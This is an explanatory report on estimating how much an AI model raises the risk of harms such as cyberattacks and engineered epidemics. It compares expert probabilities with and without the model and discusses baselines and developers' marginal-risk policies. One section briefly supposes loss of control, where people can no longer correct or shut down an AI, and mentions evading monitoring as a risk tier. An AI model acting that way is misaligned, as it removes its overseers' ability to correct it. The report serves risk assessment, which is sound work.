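# Estimating the harm an AI model adds from expert probabilities with and without it

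## Uplift, baselines and expert estimates

In AI risk assessment, uplift is the increase in a harm, or in people's ability to cause it, due to access to an AI model. A company about to release a model wants to know how much more likely the release makes harms such as a costly cyberattack or a deliberately started epidemic, and regulators want to know much the same. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most capable general-purpose models. A developer who signs it commits to identifying the severe risks from its model, analysing each one, deciding whether they are acceptable, and adding safeguards if they are not. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the analysis includes estimating the probability and severity of each risk.

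Most developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these thresholds as a proxy for risk, since they don't specify the likelihood or severity of harm. To get from a capability to a likelihood, some risk models use expert estimates of the probability of harm with and without the AI model. The difference between the two probabilities is the estimated uplift.

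### Why counting past events is not enough

Actuaries can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past accidents, but the harms at issue here have often happened rarely or never. Suppose a certain catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year without AI and a 0.5% chance with it. The chance of seeing no cases in fifty years is about 90% at the lower rate and about 78% at the higher one, so a record with no cases is weak evidence for either rate over the other. Developers also replace frontier models within months, so nobody has fifty years of data on one.

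Data are scarce on both sides of the comparison. New capabilities have no history, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that data on the world without AI are often lacking too. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks, though this bound gives little information about any one model's share of it. There are far more data on cybercrime, but models and attack statistics change together, so an analyst who sees more attacks this year cannot easily tell which model, if any, is responsible. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI are more direct, but they are expensive, and their results go out of date as new models arrive.

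Researchers therefore turn to elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from experts. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe it as a tool for critical decisions where data are absent or uninformative. Nuclear regulators have long used it.

### Two probabilities and two ways to compare them

The baseline probability, p0, is the probability of a harm over a stated period without the AI model or capability in question. The with-model probability, p1, is the probability of the same harm over the same period with that model or capability available. (What "without" means is a choice in itself: Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list baselines that range from unaided human performance to a competitor's model.) Two numbers summarise the comparison:

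- absolute uplift, D = p1 − p0, in percentage points;
- the uplift ratio, R = p1 / p0.

Many authors call D the marginal risk. The same subtraction works for expected deaths or dollars.

D and R can give very different impressions of the same change. Suppose a model raises the probability of one harm from 0.2% to 0.5% and of another from 20% to 20.3%. D is 0.3 percentage points in both cases, but R is 2.5 for the rare harm and 1.015 for the common one. Converting between D and R requires p0, since D = p0 × (R − 1).

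Decisions that weigh harm against something else require D. If either invented harm would kill 100,000 people, the model adds 300 expected deaths a year, and this is the figure to compare with a legal limit or with the lives the model might save through medical research. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a limit on D, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They also imagine a company that accepts "a 0.01% increase" in the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon, which could mean two things. From a baseline of 0.2%, an increase of 0.01 percentage points gives 0.21%, while a relative increase of 0.01% gives 0.20002%.

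R is enough for some narrower purposes. If two models face the same baseline, the one with the higher ratio also adds more harm, whatever the baseline is. Williams and colleagues make the related point that relative comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Ratios also suit scenarios in which several steps must all succeed, because the scenario's probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. If AI raises one step from 25% to 30%, a ratio of 1.2, and doesn't change the others, the whole scenario becomes 1.2 times as likely. The five-point difference doesn't carry over in the same way. If the remaining steps have a combined probability of 2%, the scenario goes from 0.5% to 0.6%, so D is only 0.1 percentage points. An analyst can therefore compare the steps' ratios to find where AI helps an attacker most, but still needs the baseline to estimate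 how much harm follows.

Koessler and colleagues considered AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They advised companies to use risk limits mainly to help set their capability thresholds.

### One elicitation from start to finish

Researchers in this field repeatedly use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see one another's answers and then answer again. The protocol grew out of Australian government work on biosecurity, and researchers refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues described it for conservation scientists in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

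Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, applied the protocol to AI in a small pilot. The pilot covered one step of a cybercrime scenario, in which a criminal group targeting a large company tries to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the probability of success at 25% without a language model, and the organisers gave the experts that figure as p0. The experts then estimated p1, the probability of success with a hypothetical model. The organisers described this model by the hardest exercise it could reliably solve in Cybench, a set of forty cybersecurity puzzles. They used five exercises of increasing difficulty, so the experts had five values of p1 to estimate.

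In the *Investigate* step, each expert first works alone. In the full protocol, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a confidence between 50% and 100% that the range contains the truth. The best guess comes after the limits because people who name it first tend to anchor on it and set their limits too close. The analyst then widens or narrows each range to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for p1 is 30%, with a range of 26% to 45% and 60% confidence in that range. To bring this to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives a range of about 25% to 50%. Although the analyst replaces the expert's confidence level, asking for it is useful because earlier research found that the extra question made experts less overconfident.

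When experts estimate the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues don't ask how confident they are that their range contains the true value, because the answer would be a probability about a probability. Murray and colleagues keep this question in their later methodology for AI risk. That is defensible when experts estimate a success rate over many attempts, since the rate has a true value that a range can contain or miss. The answer is harder to interpret for a one-off catastrophe. The Cybench pilot used a simpler procedure than either. Each expert had seven and a half minutes per exercise to read the material and enter one probability with a short reason.

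In the *Discuss* step, the experts see each other's figures, and a facilitator asks for the reasons behind the widest differences. The experts don't have to agree. The aim is to share evidence and to find out whether everyone has understood the question in the same way, which often they have not. In one exercise that Hemming and colleagues report, a panel estimated the density of starfish on a reef. The average best guess was 10.16, almost entirely because of one expert, as nobody else had gone above 0.5. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

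In the *Estimate* step, each expert gives a second answer, again in private, and may repeat the first. The pilot allowed two and a half minutes for this, after five minutes of discussion. A remote elicitation that follows the standard plan takes weeks.

In the *Aggregate* step, the analyst combines the second-round answers. The guide recommends the ordinary average. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is less sensitive to a single extreme answer like the one in the starfish case, so Murray and colleagues use it to summarise first-round answers. Analysts usually report it with the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the answers.

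The pilot's panel concluded that the language models of late 2024 raised the probability from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

### Noise and bias

That last range is wide, and the individual answers show why. Two of the seven experts had misread the question, so the researchers set their answers aside. The other five had worked in two separate discussion groups. For the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, they gave these values of p1:

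| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The median rose from 40% to 55% because one expert changed their mind. Against a baseline of 25%, this doubled D from 15 points to 30. The interquartile range widened from 35–55% to 33–60%, but the answers within each group moved closer together. Group A had come to think that many criminal groups lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. Group B thought that tidy puzzles have little to do with messy real operations.

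Two kinds of error are at work in any such panel. Noise is scatter that differs from expert to expert or from one occasion to the next, and it shrinks with averaging. Bias is error that the experts share, and averaging leaves it where it was. If the noise in one judgment has a standard deviation of s, the shared bias is b, and n experts err independently apart from that bias, then the expected squared error of their average is

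b² + s²/n.

With a bias of 5 points and noise of 10, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 6.7 points for a panel of five and about 5.5 for a panel of twenty, and it never falls below 5, however large the panel.

The noise term is the reason to consult several people. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones. But the formula assumes independence, as does the usual way of combining answers under IDEA, according to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023). Discussion makes answers less independent. It clears up misunderstandings, as with the starfish, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the whole group. On the fourth exercise, at most one of the pilot's two groups can have been close to the truth, and adding more experts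 persuaded by the same argument would not have brought the other group any closer. A narrow interquartile range is therefore evidence of agreement but not necessarily of accuracy.

The pilot had other possible sources of bias. Some participants said they felt drawn to raise their answer each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. The experts also saw the 25% figure from the start, whereas Hemming and colleagues advise withholding background information until after the first round because people may anchor on it. On the easiest exercise, all five final answers fell between 25.5% and 28%. This narrow range could be due to anchoring, although the experts' written reasons suggest they thought such a weak model would be of little use.

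### Three ways to arrive at the added harm

An estimate of D can come from any of three questions. The hypothetical harm whose probability rises from 0.2% to 0.5% a year illustrates all three.

| Procedure | Question to the expert | Answer | Route to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting two elicited levels | How likely is the harm this year without the model? And with it? | 0.2%; 0.5% | p1 − p0 |
| Eliciting the ratio | How many times as likely does the model make the harm? | 2.5 | p0 × (R − 1), with p0 from elsewhere |
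| Eliciting the added harm | In 1,000 years like this one, how many more would see the harm because of the model? | 3 | The answer is D: 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 points |

A perfectly consistent expert would arrive at 0.3 points by every method. Real experts make mistakes, which affect each method differently. With subtraction, errors in both levels affect D. With an elicited ratio, an error in the baseline scales the result. If p0 is really 0.4%, for example, the same ratio of 2.5 gives 0.6 points. A direct question about the added harm needs no baseline, but few experts have ever had to estimate that quantity.

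The question put to experts determines which procedure a study used, and the published result may not show which one it was. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% given certain AI capabilities. A reader can divide the second estimate by the first to get a fivefold increase, but any error in either estimate carries over into that ratio. The Cybench pilot also used a form of subtraction, in which the organisers fixed p0 at 25% and experts estimated only p1. The spread in their answers therefore reflects disagreement about p1 alone, and any error in the 25% affects D without showing up in that spread.

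Murray and colleagues come close to combining all three when they use a language model as a simulated expert. They instruct it to choose a with-model probability and then check that figure in three ways: as a multiple of the baseline, as a level in its own right, and as a difference from the baseline. The ratio and the difference are only checks, and the number entered in the risk model is still a level.

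## Which two situations the estimates compare

An expert who gives p0 and p1 is comparing two situations, and whoever writes the question has to specify both. The situation without the model is usually harder to specify. It could be a world with no AI, a world with the internet but no chatbots, the present world with the models other companies have released, or a world where the same model is available behind safeguards. The uplift depends on which of these the expert pictures.

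### Four meanings of "without the model"

Interest in the baseline grew out of a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour) anyone can download. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others suggested in an early policy brief judging open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

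Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also did two preliminary analyses of the marginal risk of open models. They judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. When they made the first judgment, in early 2024, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. They noted that their procedure doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

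Research on biological risk went through a similar change. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to look for information relevant to an attack. The organisers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they had no comparison group with only the internet. RAND later assigned 45 people at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference between the plans they produced. Those results apply to early models and to planning on paper. RAND also tested a narrower question than the organisers of the first exercise seemed to, because its baseline already included everything a determined person could find online.

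The choice of which two situations to compare can greatly change the estimate of added harm. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would bring the yearly risk of some catastrophe to 0.5%.

| Situation without the release | p0 | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 0.20% | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Internet but no chatbot | 0.25% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Models already released | 0.40% | 0.10 | 1.25 |
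| This model, with safeguards | 0.42% | 0.08 | 1.19 |

All four rows can be correct at once. The first gives the combined effect of all AI, including this model, and the third gives what this model adds to the rest. The last row gives the value of the safeguards, which is the relevant figure for a company choosing between open release and controlled access. Kapoor and colleagues recommend making that comparison explicitly, so that analysts examine how well a closed model's safeguards work instead of assuming they work.

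The two situations should differ only in access to the AI model. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) compares pairs of scenarios, such as one in which a person has a search engine and another in which the same person has a search engine and a chatbot. The person's skill, time and goal stay the same. If one expert pictures a novice and another pictures a trained biologist, their estimates of uplift will differ even if they agree about the model.

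### The baselines in developers' frameworks

Williams and colleagues collected the wording on marginal risk from developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they handle severe risks. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer and date of version | Comparison in the wording |
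|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | The harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model" |
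| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they might lower their own safeguards in that situation. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI attached more conditions. It would first have to rigorously confirm the other developer's position and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

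OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses several baselines. Its first biological threshold concerns help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", while a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research refers to the productivity of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. OpenAI considers competitors' models only afterwards, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. A model can therefore cross the biological threshold and still get weaker safeguards because of what a rival has done.

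The 2021 baseline also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the existing cybersecurity threshold to a new model.

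### Small steps and rising risk

Critics of the competitor baseline object that it lets risk grow in steps that each look negligible. Suppose every new model makes a catastrophe 1.1 times as likely as it was with existing models, and each company considers that acceptable. If the risk starts at 0.2% a year, ten releases raise it to 0.52% and twenty raise it to 1.35%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same argument about models that look safe individually. A limit on D would slow the growth but not stop it. If each release added 0.02 percentage points, twenty releases would bring the risk to 0.6%.

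European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, under a rule called GAMAB, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites as a precedent. But GAMAB requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, so it doesn't allow even small increases in danger. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is often used alongside existing ones.

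The reply to the critics is that the small number correctly answers the company's question. If anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm, however high the total risk has become. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for open models that only reproduce cheap and accessible capabilities. It adds that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm follows later, and recommends new tests whenever developers materially change a model's training, tools or form of release.

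For misuse, the reply holds only under conditions that Williams and colleagues consider doubtful. Criminals would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The company would also need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which companies have trouble establishing even for their own models.

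The comparison can also miss harm when several models are each sufficient to cause it. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and the risk rises from 0.2% to 0.5% whether one or both are available. Removing either model alone changes nothing, so each has a D of zero, yet together they add 0.3 percentage points. Neither would be "uniquely enabling" in Meta's sense. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has been in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner could claim to have made no difference, but some courts would hold them all liable. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in including models that competitors are expected to release in the "without" situation, since each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

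The reply is therefore sound for a single decision about a true duplicate, but the objection is sound for a rule that every company follows. A company can address both by reporting one figure relative to the models now available, which helps with the decision at hand, and another relative to a fixed date, which shows the accumulated risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

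### Learning about a capability and causing a release

In many surveys, experts estimate how likely a harm is if AI reaches some capability. This conditional forecast includes everything the expert would infer from learning that AI had reached it. If one company's model reaches the capability, other companies probably have something similar or soon will. The gap between forecasts with and without the capability can therefore be much larger than the effect of releasing one model.

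Suppose a company has nearly finished a model, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends on whether the company releases it and whether rivals have released equivalent models, as follows.

| Rivals' models | Company does not release | Company releases | Effect of release (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 |
| Weaker | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 |

An expert who hears of the release takes it as a sign that the whole field has advanced, and puts the chance of equivalent rival models at 90%. Without a release, the expert would put that chance at 10%. The forecast given a release is then 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.8% = 1.43%, and the forecast given no release is 0.1 × 1.4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.32%. The gap is 1.11 percentage points.

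But the company already has the model, and holding it back won't make its rivals' models any weaker. If the chance that the rivals' models are equivalent is 90% whether or not the company releases its own, the release adds 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15 points. Most of the 1.11 points came from what the expert learned about other companies.

Inferences about defences can lower a conditional forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies and suppliers of synthetic DNA also adopted certain safeguards. An expert who is asked only about the capability, but expects it to prompt those safeguards, will give a forecast nearer 0.4%. That is appropriate if the model's release would itself cause governments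 and companies to act, because their reaction is then part of its effect. If they would have acted anyway, the safeguards belong in both situations, with and without the model.

To estimate the effect of a release, the organiser should first tell experts that the company has the model, then ask for the probability of harm with and without its release. The question might also describe rivals' models and present defences, which are the same in both cases, and specify that the company either releases the model or keeps it internal for a year. Experts can still disagree about the consequences, but they don't have to guess what else changes with the release.

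### Why an unconditional forecast is not p0

A different mistake is to use an unconditional forecast as the baseline, p0. In the biorisk survey, the median forecast was 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The summary of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* presents the other median, 0.3%, as the baseline, but one of its charts labels the corresponding forecast as unconditional. An unconditional forecast covers all possible futures, including those in which the capability arrives, so it is higher than p0 whenever the capability has some chance of arriving and would raise the risk.

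If u is the unconditional forecast and q is the chance that the capability arrives, a consistent forecaster's numbers satisfy

u = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0,

and so

p0 = (u − q × p1) / (1 − q).

Suppose the expert thought the capability had a 10% chance of arriving by the date in the question. Futures with the capability would then contribute 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.15 percentage points of the 0.3% overall risk. Futures without it would contribute the other 0.15 points and have a 90% chance, so p0 would be 0.15% / 0.9, or about 0.17%, and R would be 9 instead of 5.

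The result depends on q, and R is far more sensitive to it than D.

| Chance of the capability (q) | p0 | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 1.20 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.24% | 1.26 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.33 | 9 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 1.41 | 17 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.50 | undefined |

The table stops at 20% because a higher q would make p0 negative. With q at 25%, for instance, futures with the capability would alone contribute 0.375%, more than the whole unconditional forecast of 0.3%. In general, q can't exceed u / p1, which here is 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. The cap is lower for anyone who believes some risk would remain without the capability. If p0 is at least 0.1%, q can be at most about 14%.

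An organiser can use this as a check by also asking each expert for q. An expert who gives 0.3% and 1.5% but considers the capability more likely than not is being inconsistent and needs to revise at least one of the three answers. The check applies only to individuals' answers. Group medians may not satisfy the equation even if every expert is consistent, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people.

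Most of the experts expected this capability after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey. For an expert who accepts that result, q is now 100%, so the unconditional forecast must equal p1. The expert can't keep 0.3% as today's risk and 1.5% as the conditional forecast. They have to raise the unconditional forecast to 1.5%, lower the conditional one, or settle somewhere in between. Lowering the conditional forecast could be reasonable, because someone who had imagined that a model this good at the test would appear alongside many other advances might think it less dangerous when it arrives early and alone.

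The 0.17% is the risk if AI doesn't reach that one level on that one test. AI could still help an attacker in other ways, so the figure doesn't describe a world without AI.

### Loss of control

Some harms can't happen without AI. The main example is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. With no AI at all, p0 is zero by definition, so D equals p1 and R is undefined. Murray and colleagues note that their method, which starts from a baseline without language models, applies differently here. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI creates from harms that it makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and prefer limits on added risk for the harms it makes worse. For risks that AI creates, experts can estimate the total risk and compare it with an absolute limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* needs no comparison with a world without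 the model, because it defines its tiers for loss of control by a model's abilities, such as evading monitoring.

A developer can still compare its model with existing ones, but careless rivals hardly reduce the risk that its model adds. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double that risk. If each model has an independent 1% chance, the total is 1.99%, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would on its own. If the two systems could also help each other, the second might add more than 1 point. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a developer to a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other badly secured laboratories hardly reduce the risk that this one adds.

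This changes when the individual risks are large. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagreed, with the example of three developers whose independent risks are 80% each. The total risk is 99.2% with all three and 96% without one of them, so each adds only 3.2 points despite being 80% likely to cause the catastrophe by itself. Here the developer's own p1 is more informative than its D, and anyone judging by D alone would excuse all three.

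### Cybercrime once attackers use AI

Cybercrime existed long before language models, so an AI-free baseline makes sense in principle, but in late 2026 nobody can observe it any longer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, defined their baseline as a world where attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest task in the benchmarks they used. They relied mostly on statistics from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. Those years fit the definition only approximately, since GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. When they wrote in late 2025, a newer model solved 60%, and they cited cases from that year in which AI had meaningfully helped attackers.

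Attack figures from 2026 therefore include crimes committed with and without AI. Suppose criminals would cause $100 billion of damage a year without AI, now cause $150 billion, and would cause $180 billion after a new model's release. An analyst who uses this year's figure as the baseline gets an uplift of $30 billion. That correctly measures the new model's effect on the present world, but it leaves out the $50 billion that earlier models already added. Labelling the $150 billion "without AI" would hide that $50 billion.

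An estimate of losses in a world without AI has to remove the new AI defences as well as the attackers' AI tools. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described AI as changing the speed, scale and economics of cybersecurity for both attackers and defenders. Losses without AI might therefore be higher or lower than an estimate that removes only the attackers' tools.

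If investigators knew which attackers used AI, they could try the same calculation as for the unconditional forecast. Say 30% of all attempts succeed, half of all attempts involve AI, and 40% of the attempts with AI succeed. The success rate without AI is then (30% − 0.5 × 40%) / 0.5 = 20%. But the attackers who don't use AI may be less skilled or choose easier targets, so the difference between the two groups' rates measures what AI adds only if both groups would have done equally well without it.

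For the situation with AI, Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and makes full use of it. Their uplift is the difference between a world where AI gives no attacker significant help and one where every attacker uses it fully. A new model released in late 2026 enters a world somewhere between the two. Its effect depends on how many attackers start using AI because of it, and on how much it improves on the tools that the others already have.

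## How existing risk models produce the two estimates

Published risk models differ in who estimates the harm with and without AI. The same expert may supply both numbers, or an analyst may set the baseline from historical data and ask other people how AI would change it. This matters because an error in both estimates can partly cancel when an analyst compares them, while an error in only one directly changes the uplift estimate.

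Three studies from 2025 show the main designs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for overall probabilities in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Righetti (2025) built a model of bioterrorism in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and ran it twice, changing some inputs for the second run. In their study of cybercrime, Murray and colleagues built nine models and tied the inputs to AI benchmark scores.

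| Study | Harm | Who supplied the baseline | Who supplied the estimate with AI | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Each participant | The same participant | The person, the harm and the year |
| Righetti | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, started by a lone attacker | Righetti | Righetti | The model and most of its inputs |
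| Murray and colleagues | Yearly economic damage in each of nine scenarios | The researchers, from historical data, with one expert reviewing each model | Nine experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the others | The scenario and its list of factors |

### Asking for the whole probability

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, generalists chosen for a record of accurate predictions, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The organisers had invited about 1,500 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took many hours. If those who took part were more worried about epidemics than those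 who declined, both of their estimates would be too high.

Participants first estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen hypotheses about what language models could do. The published comparisons assume that testers found the capability in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves about two years for it to have an effect. The median expert's initial estimate of 0.3% rose to 1.5% under the hypothesis that AI matched a top team of virologists. Several other capabilities produced increases of similar size, and the superforecasters' answers resembled the experts'.

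The often-quoted fall to 0.4% is from 1.25%, the forecast for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, not from the 1.5% forecast. The 0.4% forecast assumes that AI companies must keep their model weights private and guard against attempts to bypass safeguards, and that major economies require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, lowering the 0.3% baseline. Subtracting 0.3% from 0.4% would therefore understate the uplift with these measures in place. If the baseline with screening were 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points.

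The charts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might change if the institute surveyed another sample of similar experts, not how far apart the individual answers are. A later survey gives some idea of that spread. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters a similar question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. The second figure is 200 times the first, whereas the median expert in the earlier survey thought AI would multiply the risk by five.

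A single probability for the whole outcome also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. One expert may answer 1.5% because they expect AI to help more people succeed in making a virus, and another because they expect it to lead more people to try. A laboratory trial that found no benefit from AI should change the first expert's estimate much more than the second's.

### Running one model twice

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, separated those two possibilities. His model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation and try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He chose them partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to improve their chances. The model excludes states, larger groups and laboratory accidents, so he regards its results as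 a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

L, O and R depend on education, L most of all. Righetti therefore estimated these three and A separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else he considered relevant. The table gives the values in that order.

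| Parameter | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A: people with the education and money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same |
| R: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
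| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same |

(Righetti's results tables describe O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. His text defines it as a success rate, and he gives biologists the higher value because he thinks them better able to overcome the obstacles.)

The product of A, L and O is the number of people capable of carrying out such an attack. Multiplying it by R gives the expected number of attempts a year by capable people, and multiplying that by E gives the expected number of epidemics a year. At rates this low, the expected number is almost the same as the probability of at least one epidemic in a year.

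#### Where the baseline comes from

Righetti set the baseline himself after comparing several sources for each parameter. He rates the evidence for A and D as strong, because statistics exist on degrees and wealth, and the literature on natural pandemics is large. The evidence for L, R and E is much weaker. An earlier panel had put the share of biologists who could make a virus at 55–75%, while answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 11%. Righetti settled on 20%.

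To estimate R, he looked at past attempts to obtain biological weapons and at other rare forms of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. The biological weapons attempts suggested a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, and the other violence suggested about 0.1. He chose 0.03. For E, he relied heavily on private conversations with experts and published less of his reasoning because the subject is sensitive.

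The baseline is therefore one person's judgment informed by many sources. Righetti also co-wrote the survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* and used it for several parameters, so agreement between his model and the survey is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated studies.

#### What changes with AI

The scenario with AI assumes two test results. In the first, a randomized controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In the second, AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

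The first result gives the model one number directly, raising L for science graduates from 1% to 11%. Righetti infers the other changes. He doubles L for biologists, because an AI system that helps graduates this much would probably help biologists too, and raises L tenfold for the third group. He also doubles R for everyone except the biologists, since people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at.

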